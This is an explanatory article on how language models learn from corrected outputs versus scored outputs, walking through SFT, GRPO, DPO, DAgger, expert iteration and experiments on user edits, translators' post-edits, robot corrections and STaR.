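# What models learn from corrected outputs and from scored outputs

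## How does training on a correction differ from training on a score?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, then adjust its behaviour in post-training. In post-training, a person or another program judges the model's output by either rewriting it or giving it a numerical score. If the judge rewrites the output, developers train the model to imitate the rewrite. If the judge scores it, they train the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

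Most developers combine the two methods. The recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is typical. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), training began with imitation of filtered worked solutions, followed by a long stretch of learning from scores, then more imitation with about 800,000 samples, and finally more learning from scores. It is therefore hard to tell from a finished model what either method contributed, so a comparison has to start from how each changes the model's probabilities.

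### Terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which describes a learner as a policy, a rule that gives each possible next action a probability depending on the situation. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat. Its policy turns the heater on or off according to the room's temperature, and its reward, or score, is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The full sequence of temperatures, heater actions and rewards is called a trajectory.

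For a language model, the situation is the context, which is everything the model has available when it picks its next token, including the request, the words it has already written and the results of any program it has run. The action is the next token or, for agents that use tools, a whole turn. The trajectory is everything the model produces and observes during one task. The critic judges the output, and can be a person, a stronger model, a reward model (a network that predicts how people would rate a text) or the same model following written instructions.

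Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of supplied target outputs. If a critic has changed some or all of an output to make the target, that target is a corrected trajectory. If the critic scores an output without changing it, that output is a scored sample. Reinforcement learning (RL) raises or lowers the probability of the model's own samples according to their scores.

A raw score is a poor guide to whether training should make an answer more or less likely, because 0.6 may be good on a hard task and bad on an easy one. RL methods therefore usually use the advantage, which is the score minus the average score. If four answers to a question score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the advantage is +0.75 for the good answer and −0.25 for each of the others. Subtracting the average makes individual updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

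The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, lies from another, Q:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model is zero when their output probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Developers often subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep the trained model from moving too far from the starting one as training raises its score.

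### A common formula

Corrections and scores look like different kinds of training, but most methods of either kind share one mathematical form. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, describe each round of training as a search for the model parameters θ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_s,\;a\sim p_a(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\,w(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big]-\lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$$

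Here *s* is a context, *a* is a target action, π(*a*|*s*) is the policy's probability of *a* given *s*, *w* is a weight, and E is an average over the training data. The last term is an optional penalty, such as a KL divergence from an earlier version of the model. Training attaches a target action to each collected context and adjusts the model to make the weighted log-probability of the targets as high as possible. A positive weight raises the target's probability, a negative weight lowers it, and a weight of zero has no effect. Contexts, targets and weights count as fixed data during the update.

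What distinguishes one method from another is where the contexts come from, where the target actions come from, and what weight each target gets.

| Method | Contexts | Target actions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | The teacher's trajectories | The teacher's | 1 |
| Policy-gradient RL | The model's own trajectories | The model's own | The advantage |
| DAgger | Trajectories in which teacher and model both act, with the model's share growing | The teacher's | 1 |
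| Expert iteration | The model's own trajectories | The model's own | 1 if the sample passes a check, 0 if it fails |

Policy-gradient RL is the standard family of RL methods for language models. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is an older imitation-learning algorithm in which the learner acts and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken at each point. The learner therefore gets correct answers for situations that its own mistakes created, which gives DAgger a mathematical guarantee that plain imitation lacks. Expert iteration repeatedly samples many answers, keeps the ones that score well and fine-tunes on them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which used an earlier version of the same formula, writes a single round of this as SFT with a coefficient of one for correct answers and zero for wrong ones, so the wrong answers have no effect on training. On-policy distillation also fits the formula,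 and its weight comes from a teacher's log-probabilities.

Training a model to imitate a critic's rewrite is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the critic as teacher. If the critic rewrites the answer from the first word, every later word in the target follows the critic's wording, so the model gets no practice continuing from its own. If the critic keeps the model's opening and starts rewriting halfway through, the correction begins from text the model wrote, which makes the procedure closer to DAgger.

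In the formula, a correction is a target and a score is a weight. Li and colleagues do not claim that sharing this formula makes the algorithms equivalent, and a small example shows how much they can differ.

### A good answer with a probability of 0.001

Suppose a model gives the good answer to some question a probability of 0.001. A critic who knows the answer can write it down, and SFT raises its probability with the first update. A critic who only scores can score that answer only after the model produces it. Eight independent samples have about a 0.8% chance of including it (1 − 0.999⁸), and the model would need nearly 700 samples for an even chance of producing it at least once.

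Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of RL, averages scores over a group of answers to the same prompt. If all eight answers score 0, the average is also 0, so every advantage and every weight in the formula is 0, and the model learns nothing from that step. *I-SDPO* (2026) gives the probability of this as (1 − *p*)^*K* for *K* samples that each succeed with probability *p*. With 16 samples, it falls from 18.5% at *p* = 0.1 to only 0.33% at *p* = 0.3. Empty steps are therefore concentrated on problems that the model almost never solves, which *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the "dead zone". This zone can be large. On the hard problems in that paper, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% even with 16 tries at each.

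A correction pushes the model towards the good answer more strongly than a score does, and the difference is largest when the model rarely gives that answer. SFT on the good answer follows the gradient of log *p*, where *p* is the model's probability of giving that answer. RL with a reward of 1 for that answer and 0 for all others follows, on average, the gradient of *p*, which equals *p* times the gradient of log *p*. At *p* = 0.001, the average push from scoring is therefore a thousand times weaker than the push from a correction. It also comes in rare large steps, because the good answer has an advantage of 0.875 when it does appear among the eight samples. At *p* = 0.5, the average push from scoring is half as strong as the push from a correction.

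*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) reports a real case in a toy task whose solution is a passcode of three colours. When the passcode was green-blue-red, the model succeeded on 60% of samples before any training, and GRPO raised this to 100% within eight updates. When the passcode was red-red-green, groups of 256 samples contained no success, and the rate stayed at zero. The paper rightly limits its conclusion, allowing that GRPO might learn red-red-green perfectly well once a sample succeeded. A rare answer can also become less likely before it is ever sampled. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that probabilities must sum to one, so when training raises the probability of sampled answers, the probability of unsampled ones falls.

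Training on a correction requires a critic who can supply the good answer. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) studies a hybrid in which the model uses hints to revise its attempts after a group of failures, and a successful revision becomes a positive target. The paper proves that, for the same number of samples, the hybrid is more likely to find a success if and only if hints raise the success rate. If hints raised the rate from 0.001 to 0.3, at least one of four hinted attempts would succeed about 76% of the time. On hard problems, then, corrections help to the extent that the critic can supply answers the model cannot reach alone, or hints that lead the model to them.

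### Learning what to avoid

Scores work better than corrections when the aim is to stop a model from doing something, because an advantage can be negative, and training then makes that output less likely. Training on a correction as a single target with a weight of 1 raises the probability of that target, but gives no information about which other answers should become less likely.

Training only on good answers can make bad answers more likely too, as Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) show in *ORPO*. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the preferred answers from HH-RLHF, a collection of answer pairs with one answer in each pair marked as better. The log-probability of the rejected answers rose along with that of the preferred ones, even though the model was never trained on the rejected answers, and some of them ended up more probable than the preferred ones. This is probably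 because good and bad answers to the same question have much in common. Training a model to write like an assistant in a dialogue also makes the bad assistant's answer more likely, and the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) objective has no term to counteract this.

Training on scores makes it easy to lower the probability of bad outputs. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lowers the probability of low-reward samples by following the exact negative of the SFT gradient. In a group of eight samples with one success, each of the seven failures has an advantage of −0.125, so ordinary GRPO makes all seven less likely. But if all eight fail equally, each has an advantage of zero, and GRPO doesn't make any of them less likely. Lowering the probability of one bad answer may also make another bad answer more likely.

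### What a number drops and what a rewrite omits

A score leaves out most of what a written critique would contain. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one response that is redundant but correct and another that is compact but full of typos. Both might be scored 0.8. *STRIDE* (2026) makes the general point that scoring is many-to-one, so solutions with quite different errors can receive the same score, which doesn't show where or why the error occurred. A reward of 0 or 1 loses even more information, because an arithmetic slip at the end of a long derivation gets the same score as nonsense.

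RL also gives sparser feedback than SFT, which has a signal at every token. RL often has only one number at the end of an output that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, as the blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) observes. Methods without a separate network for estimating the value of each step, such as GRPO, usually give every token in the output the same advantage, so training makes the sound steps in a failed solution less likely along with the faulty one. The blog post nonetheless takes it as given that RL on language models succeeds, and describes this as puzzling.

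*Critique-GRPO* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that the information a score leaves out should matter in practice, since a critique that contains strictly more than a 0-or-1 reward lets a learner rule out wrong hypotheses sooner. Luo and colleagues tested this by having one model, GPT-5-nano, write a critique and a score for each answer. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter model learned from the scores through GRPO. Another learned to produce answers with the critique placed before the question, so that a favourable critique could be put there at test time to prompt a good answer. After further rounds on fresh samples, the copy trained with critiques averaged 38.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 38.4% for GRPO and 27.0% before training. The two methods nearly tied, which may be expected in mathematics, where correctness is most of what a critic has to report about a solution.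 In *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) found that written feedback worked better on science questions and programming, but RL from outcomes alone still did better on hard mathematics and with models fresh from pretraining.

Unlike a score, a rewrite is rich in detail, but it doesn't mark which details matter. Suppose a model answers a question about a painkiller, and the critic changes "is safe" to "is usually safe", adds a sentence about liver disease, cuts a joke and moves a comma. The critic cared about the liver warning, but the formula gives every token of the rewrite a weight of 1, including the comma and the words the critic left alone. The target also doesn't include the reason for the warning, which is that a reader might come to harm.

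Developers could keep the reason for a correction in the training data. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the full record of a correction as a triple of input, critique and revised output. Early work trained on the revised output and dropped the critique. Later methods put the critique into the context so that the model could learn how a given critique leads to a given change. This risks teaching the model to follow any critique, including a mistaken one.

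### Telling values from surface edits

A model trained on a thousand rewrites like the one about the painkiller might learn to put the reader's safety first, to mention the liver, or to write "usually" often. All three would produce much the same text on further questions about painkillers, so a test made up only of such questions cannot distinguish them.

A test can show whether a model has learned more than the wording of the edits by putting it in situations where that wording doesn't help and checking whether its choices still follow the critic's. The model might run a pharmacy's ordering software, where it has no reader to warn and decides only whether to release an order that combines two dangerous drugs. Or the old wording might fit the topic but be wrong for the case, as when someone has taken an overdose and needs to be told plainly to call an ambulance. A model that has learned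 only the edits will hedge here, where the critic would not. Value transfer means that the trained model chooses as the critic would in situations where no training example supplies wording to copy.

The test needs the critic's actual choices in the new situations, because an experimenter's guess at what the critic values is a poor substitute. It also needs the same model from before the training for comparison, since pretraining alone may have made the model careful about drugs. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the model may not have known that the combination was dangerous.

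Models that learn from scores need the same test. RL from human feedback had an early reputation as "just style transfer". Lambert objects that style is a large part of what makes an answer useful, but he also says this training often produced models that had mainly learned to write long answers. This became so common that AlpacaEval and WildBench, two automatic evaluations of chat models, now correct for length. A tendency toward long answers is as much a surface feature as the word "usually", and a model can learn it from scores alone.

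However a model is trained, evaluations measure its behaviour. A model that holds back the dangerous order has chosen as the critic would in one simulated pharmacy. Anyone who describes the model's "values" is predicting that it will show the same pattern of choices elsewhere, and the evidence for that prediction covers roughly the range of situations that people have tested.

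## What does a model learn when the same edit is used as an answer, a preference or a cost?

When someone asks a writing assistant for an email and edits the draft before sending it, the assistant's log holds the request, the draft and the edited version. A developer can train a model to imitate the edited email, to prefer it to the draft, or to write drafts that need less editing. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses all three uses of the same log, so any difference between them comes from how training treats the edits.

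### Three objectives

Call the request *x*, the draft *y* and the user's version *y*′, which is identical to *y* if the user changes nothing. The model that wrote the drafts is π_ref, and E is an average, here taken over the log. Imitation is SFT on the edited text:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(y'\mid x)\big]$$

The draft plays no part in this objective. Preference learning uses both texts. Misra and colleagues use direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model:

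$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y')-\beta\,\Delta(y)\big)\big],\qquad \Delta(z)=\log\pi(z\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid x)$$

Here Δ(*z*) is how much training has raised the log-probability of a text *z*, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling constant. The expression inside σ is a margin that grows when training raises the edit's probability more than the draft's, or lowers it less.

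Learning from cost starts with the edit distance between *y* and *y*′, the smallest number of tokens someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. A model learns to predict this cost for any draft, and RL then looks for a policy with a low predicted cost that stays close to π_ref:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\bar f(x,y)+\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

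The prediction f̄ is deliberately pessimistic. It is the highest cost predicted by any cost model consistent with the log. This keeps the policy away from drafts that seem to have a low cost only because the log contains nothing like them.

Imitation makes the edit the training target, with a weight of 1. DPO gives the edit a positive weight and the draft an equal negative weight. Both weights start at β/2 in size and shrink as the margin between the edit and the draft grows. RL on cost gives weights only to answers the model samples itself, so the user's words never become a target.

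Suppose again that a critic edits an answer about a painkiller by adding "usually", inserting a warning about liver disease, cutting a joke and moving a comma. Imitation teaches the model to write the final text, which doesn't include the joke. DPO also lowers the probability of the draft, including the joke. Edit distance counts the words and punctuation marks inserted or deleted. If the warning has ten words and the joke, elsewhere in the answer, has twelve, the joke adds 12 to the cost, the warning 10, the comma 2 and "usually" 1. The joke therefore adds the most to the cost, even though the critic cared most about the warning.

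### What the theory assumes about editors

Misra and colleagues compare each trained model with an ideal policy, which minimizes expected edit cost plus a penalty for moving away from π_ref. This policy therefore favors answers that users tend to leave alone. If users routinely miss some kind of error, answers containing it can count as ideal.

The analysis of imitation and DPO relies on an assumption about how people edit, which the paper calls the balance equation:

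$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi_\star(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}$$

Here *q*(*y*′|*x*,*y*) is the probability that the user edits *y* into *y*′, and π⋆ is the ideal policy. If the ideal policy gives *y*′ a probability of 0.6 and *y* 0.2, the user must be three times as likely to edit *y* into *y*′ as to do the reverse. Users may sometimes make an answer worse, as long as their edits keep to this ratio. Someone who always replaces "begin" with "start" and never does the reverse breaks the assumption, unless the ideal policy never writes "begin".

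The balance equation implies that draft–edit pairs follow the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption in preference learning that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference in their quality. This justifies using DPO on edits, even though a person writes each edit and bases it on the draft.

The paper also assumes that, whatever the draft, the user produces the single best answer with probability at least γ. The two assumptions imply a contraction lemma, which is that editing multiplies a policy's distance from the ideal by at most 1 − γ. Distance here is total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set of answers.

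The proof has two steps. First, by the balance equation, editing drafts from the ideal policy would leave their distribution unchanged. Second, a share γ of the probability goes to the best answer whatever the draft, so the draft can affect only the remaining 1 − γ.

Suppose the draft policy is 0.5 from the ideal. The edited texts will be at most 0.1 from the ideal if the editor reaches the best answer with probability 0.8, but may be as far as 0.4 from it if that probability is 0.2. A model that imitates the edited texts perfectly ends up at the same distance from the ideal as they are.

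Repeated rounds help, because the user can edit the new model's drafts and training can continue from those edits. If the model imitates the edits perfectly each time, the weaker editor's limit falls from 0.4 to 0.32 and then to 0.256, and it takes eight rounds to get below 0.1. Misra and colleagues also analyse this repeated procedure and prove that its average shortfall per answer tends towards zero.

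For a fixed log, they prove a separate bound for each objective:

- **Imitation** has an error term that shrinks with more data and another that does not. The permanent term depends on how far the drafts were from the ideal and how much of that distance the editors left. More edits of the same quality cannot remove it.
- **DPO** has no permanent term, so enough data can bring it as close to the ideal as desired. The amount needed depends on coverage. If a policy can look right on the logged pairs and still be wrong on the answers it would itself give, DPO needs far more pairs.
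- **RL on cost** has no permanent term either, and its bound does not need the balance equation. It needs more data when the cost is hard to predict or when the old model rarely gave ideal answers.

The last condition can be severe. If the ideal policy always gives one answer and the old model gave it with probability 0.001, the part of the bound that comes from learning the cost is a thousand times larger than if the old model had always given that answer. But these bounds are upper limits on the data required, so we can't use them to rank the methods on a real task.

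### An experiment with simulated editors

To test the theory, Misra and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small language model, write summaries and emails based on articles from four domains. A larger model, Qwen 3 32B, simulated the user. Each domain had a set of user preferences, such as a structured text with a professional greeting and closing. The writing model received neither the preferences nor the name of the domain, so it had to infer the user's preferences from the article.

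A strong editor applied every preference for the domain, and a weak editor applied only a random subset each time. Each training log contained 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails from one kind of editor. At test time, a strong editor always revised the model's 200 answers for each task. The table shows the average edit distance divided by the length of the model's answer, so lower is better. A value above 1 means the editor made more edits than the answer had tokens.

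| Training | Summaries, strong editor | Summaries, weak editor | Emails, strong editor | Emails, weak editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT on the edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO objectives combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choice among the trained models at test time | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, imitation nearly halved the cost when the data came from strong editors but barely changed it when the data came from weak editors, which fits the lemma. DPO on the strong editors' summaries did worse than no training at all, but it beat imitation on the weak editors' summaries and on emails from both groups. The editor's strength alone therefore doesn't determine which signal works better.

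The gap between imitation and DPO on weak editors' summaries is less secure than some of the others. Imitation's result varied by 0.19 across three training runs, which is more than the gap itself. The gap also disappeared when Misra and colleagues replaced the test user with Llama 3.3 70B, with imitation at 0.77 and DPO at 0.78. DPO still did better on emails and still failed on strong editors' summaries.

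DPO's failure probably reflects unstable training rather than a lack of information in the pairs. Models trained with DPO, alone or combined with SFT, tended to repeat themselves until they hit the length limit, and Misra and colleagues had to trim the repetitions before scoring. They also chose settings by how probable each model made held-out edits, which SFT optimises directly. On the same strong editors' summaries, adding DPO to SFT improved the score from 0.54 to 0.21, so the comparison with the draft was useful when combined with SFT.

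The last row of the table comes from training several models and letting an algorithm choose among them during the test, based on the edit costs it observed. This selection was the only part of the experiment that learned from cost. Misra and colleagues analysed full RL on edit cost but did not run it, citing implementation difficulties. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a model trained on cost would have done better than the other two.

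It also gives little evidence of value transfer, because the hidden preferences were about format and tone, and the test used the same domains as training. Even in those domains, the combined model sometimes mixed up its users. It wrote questions and answers for a user who wanted foreshadowing and emojis, and plain prose for one who wanted questions and answers. It had learned to produce these styles but did not reliably learn which articles to use them for.

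### Translators' corrections

Translators routinely correct a machine translation system's output before publication, so the field had a large supply of edits long before chat assistants existed. *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) compared these corrections with feedback in which annotators only mark the wrong words. Ten annotators, mostly translation students, worked on German translations of English talks. Correcting a sentence took them about five times as long as marking one.

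The researchers then trained a translation system on about a thousand sentences of either kind. For corrections, they raised the probability of the corrected text. For markings, they gave each word of the system's own translation a weight of 0.5 if the annotator left it alone and −0.5 if the annotator marked it. Both methods raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, from 23.9 to 24.6. Training on a fifth of the corrections, which took about as much work as all the markings, raised it to 24.1.

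Kreutzer and colleagues also tried a score close to edit distance. They discarded the annotators' wording and reduced each correction to one quality judgment per sentence, based on the share of words changed. On all three automatic measures, training on these judgments did as well as training on the full corrections. The result is suggestive, but the gains were small. Even training on randomly placed markings raised the BLEU score to 24.1, so some of the improvement may have come just from further training on the talks.

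The corrections were poor evidence of what was wrong. Annotators marked no errors in 26% of sentences, but when they corrected sentences instead, they left only 0.3% unchanged. In one example, a system translated the "thick" in "thick forest" with a German word that suits a book better than a forest. The annotator fixed that word but also replaced an acceptable "it was" with a longer phrase. A model that imitates the correction learns both changes, and edit distance counts both as errors.

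Annotators also missed errors that didn't make a sentence sound wrong. For example, the system turned the name of a program, "cadnano", into "Caboano", and the correction kept the mistake. Markings couldn't show missing words or bad word order, and annotators agreed less about how much to mark than about how much to correct.

Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) later compared imitation with preference learning on translators' edits in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*. They point out that an edit already expresses a preference, since the translator wrote it to be better than the draft. When they trained a model to imitate the edits, the uncorrected drafts also became more probable, even though training never used them. In the Russian data, the drafts rose in probability more than the edits did. Hong and colleagues had also found that imitation made rejected chat answers more probable.

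Preference training widened the gap between edit and draft, but it helped much less than imitation in Russian, which the starting model could barely translate into. That model often translated its instructions instead of the text, and it scored 65 out of 100 on one automatic quality measure. Preference training raised the score to 73, imitation to 94, and imitation followed by preference training to 95. If a model assigns very low probabilities to two translations, learning to prefer one can still leave both unlikely. In German, which the model already handled well, preference training alone did about as well as imitation.

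This agrees with the experiment by Misra and colleagues, in which the combined objective succeeded on summaries. Imitation makes good answers likely, and preference learning then teaches the model to prefer them to the drafts they replaced.

### Feedback in words

A person can also describe what is wrong with an output and leave the rewriting to a model. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, called this imitation learning from language feedback. In their experiment, GPT-3 models summarised 5,000 Reddit posts, and annotators described the most important shortcoming of each summary. A model wrote five revisions of each summary, and a model then picked the one that seemed to follow the feedback best. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions.

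The method depends on a model that can follow the feedback. In a simple test of deleting particular offensive words from a sentence, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters produced the exact target 38.5% of the time, and a version with 6.7 billion did so 8.2% of the time.

Choosing a revision was also hard. Human evaluators preferred the model's choice to a random revision 56% of the time, but they preferred the longest revision to a random one 65% of the time, even though choosing by length ignores the feedback that the model was supposed to check. Longer summaries may have covered more of the post, or the evaluators may have liked length.

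Fine-tuning on the revisions worked at least as well as fine-tuning on summaries people had written from scratch. Scheurer and colleagues got the best results by combining corrections with scores. They had the fine-tuned model write 64 summaries of each post, then used a reward model trained on people's comparisons to choose one. Evaluators preferred the chosen summaries to human-written ones 50.8% of the time. Neither kind of feedback did as well alone, which suggests that the written feedback and the comparisons carried partly different information.

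The person's explanation guides the revision but isn't part of the final training target. The later method of Luo and colleagues instead keeps the critique in the model's context. Constitutional revision, introduced in 2022, replaces the person's comments with a model's own criticism, based on written principles.

### Do small edits make better preference pairs?

Two independent answers to a question can differ in length, tone, order and facts. A model trained on a preference between them can learn any of these differences, including ones that had nothing to do with the judge's choice. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that pairing an answer with a light revision of it gives a clearer signal because the two texts differ in fewer irrelevant ways.

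The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 prompts and asked a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, to revise each answer with as few changes as possible. For comparison, GPT-4-turbo also answered the same prompts from scratch, and another dataset used these answers as the preferred ones. The researchers saved 18 versions of Llama during each training run and tested them on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

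With the most successful objective, the best version trained on revisions gained 7.65 points, while the best version trained on fresh answers lost 1.70. GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred text in both datasets, so a stronger writer can't explain the difference.

The advantage of revisions depended heavily on the training objective. With ordinary DPO, the best version trained on revisions gained only 0.55 points, and the average version got worse. On a newer set of questions, revisions only narrowly beat judge-ranked pairs of the model's own answers, by 5.95 points to 5.35. The revisions also weren't very light, differing from the originals by an average of 1,108 single-character edits, compared with 1,258 between two of the model's own answers.

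The DPO objective makes small edits both attractive and difficult to use. Before the first change, the draft and the edit contain the same words in the same context, so the positive and negative weights cancel and training concentrates on what the editor changed. After the first change, even the words the editor kept follow different text, so the weights cancel only partly. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024), a project on summaries of medical notes, objects that DPO then rewards many words in one summary while penalising the same words in the other.

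An alternative called SALT avoids this by lining up the two texts. It raises the probability of words the editor kept or added and lowers the probability of words the editor removed. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (2023), which introduced the method, found that it did better than DPO on people's edits.

The later paper *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) complicates the case for small edits. It found that preference pairs trained models poorly when a reward model gave both answers similar scores. This doesn't directly contradict D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, because a small change in wording can make a large difference in quality. For example, adding "not" to a sentence about whether a drug is safe reverses its meaning, while fixing a comma gives the model little worth learning.

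*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred answer limits what DPO can achieve, and that the choice of rejected answer often matters less. If so, revisions would help mainly because they are good answers. But it is then hard to explain why GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers failed, since they were probably good too. Both the quality of the preferred text and its relation to the draft seem to matter.

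### When the edit is worse than the model

DPO controls only the margin between the edit and the draft. If training lowers the edit's log-probability by 1 and the draft's by 3, the margin grows even though the edit has become less likely. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a Polish language model, notes that this happens especially when the two texts are similar. The model's developers therefore used a variant of DPO that penalises any fall in the preferred answer's probability.

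A fall in the probability of the preferred answer isn't always harmful. Suppose a model usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10, and it is trained on a pair in which an answer worth 8 is preferred to one worth 6. The preference is correct, but making the answer worth 8 more likely would still lower the quality of the model's answers.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed anchored preference optimization to handle both situations. One version raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. A second version lowers both, but lowers the rejected one more. In their experiments, the first worked best on GPT-4-turbo's revisions, and the second worked best on a dataset where weaker models had written about 80% of the preferred answers.

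Companies that keep years of corrections face this problem whenever they upgrade a model. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) used about 24,000 Hindi translations that older systems had produced and people had corrected. They wanted to improve a 120-billion-parameter model whose translations were already better than most of the corrected ones, but the corrected ones still followed the company's style guide more closely.

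Imitating the old corrections raised the share of translations that passed all seven automatic quality checks by only 1.8 percentage points, and DPO lowered it by 0.4 points. The new objective, StalePO, lowers the probability of both the old correction and the uncorrected text, and lowers the latter more. It also discourages reducing the probability of the model's own original translation, and limits how far the model's predictions can move at each token. StalePO raised the pass rate by 14.9 points. Professional translators, who judged a smaller sample, found a gain of 13.8 points.

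Fewer translations passed the accuracy check with this method. Dhaipule and colleagues also say that imitation is the better choice when the corrections are better than the model's own output in every respect. Their result applies to edits that get a few things right but are otherwise worse than the model's output.

The same experiment shows that edit distance can mislead. Of the trained models, the one that imitated the corrections came closest to new corrections of the old systems' output, yet it passed few additional checks. StalePO's translations were further from those corrections than the untrained model's, but many more of them passed. The corrections kept much of the old systems' wording, so closeness to them partly measured resemblance to an old system. Developers who measure distance from stored corrections can have the same problem. Misra and colleagues avoided it in their test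 by having the user edit each new answer.

### When a person steps in

The timing of a correction can also show what a person wants. Someone who watches a robot for ten seconds before taking over has accepted what it did in those ten seconds, at least provisionally. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turns both the timing and the content of corrections into preference pairs. The data came from 120 people, who made 876 usable corrections while supervising a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects.

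Wang assumes that a person who corrects a robot prefers the corrected movement to what the robot was about to do, even if the corrected movement isn't ideal. Wang also uses the timing of the correction, assuming that the robot's behaviour looked steadily worse as the intervention approached, so each moment before it was preferable to the next. A neural network learns from these pairs of preferred and less preferred behaviour to give each moment a value for how acceptable the person found it.

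Nobody can observe those values directly, so Wang tested them on two other tasks. One was to infer where the person wanted the object to go. In the runs used to choose the model design, comparing the corrected and planned movements moment by moment gave an error of 0.07 (KL divergence from the correct goal). Timing alone gave 0.16, and treating each correction as one overall comparison gave 0.70, so the details of the correction mattered a great deal.

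The other task was to predict how soon the person would intervene. Timing was the better predictor here, with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 for the moment-by-moment comparison. A model that combined timing and content did well on both tasks, even with people whose corrections it had never seen. But in the final comparison, the model that used only timing did not differ significantly from the combined one on either task. Knowing when people stepped in was enough to recover much of what they wanted, which could be useful when someone can see that a robot is going wrong but can't steer it well.

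The assumption about timing won't always hold, since a person may step in late after looking away, or early out of caution. Training on the goal-inference task also used the true goal, so the values did not come from corrections alone. Wang has not yet used the values to control a robot, so it is unclear whether a robot that learned this way would need fewer corrections.

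## What is lost when a model imitates only its own best-scored samples?

Expert iteration trains a model on its own unedited outputs. Suppose a model answers the painkiller question eight times, and only two of the answers include the warning about liver disease. The critic passes those two and discards the other six. SFT then raises the probability of those two answers. The updated model answers a new batch of questions, and the cycle repeats. Developers often call this rejection sampling, or rejection-sampling fine-tuning when they do a single round.

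As in correction, the model imitates a target with a weight of 1, but the critic only judges answers, as in scoring, so the model wrote everything in the targets. The target includes everything in a passing answer, so if one of the two answers also contains a bad joke, the model learns to imitate the joke too.

### From board games to language models

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A neural network called the apprentice played against itself to produce positions. At each position, a slower program called the expert simulated thousands of continuations to find a strong move, which the apprentice learned to imitate. The improved apprentice then guided the expert's next search towards promising moves. Search guided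 by a trained network won 97% of games against the same search without one. According to *Policy Gradient Search* (2019), AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in chess and Go, used the same kind of cycle.

The Hex expert often found a better move than the apprentice would have played, so the original method was a form of correction. Anthony and colleagues point out that one version becomes DAgger if the expert stops improving. Most versions for language models have no search, so the "expert" is just the model plus a filter, and it can't do better than the best answer the model samples.

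Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known early method for training a language model on its own best-scored samples, the Self-Taught Reasoner (*STaR*). They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning on thousands of questions. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the fine-tuned model to generate the next round. For questions the model got wrong, they gave it the answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training. On a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the trained model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

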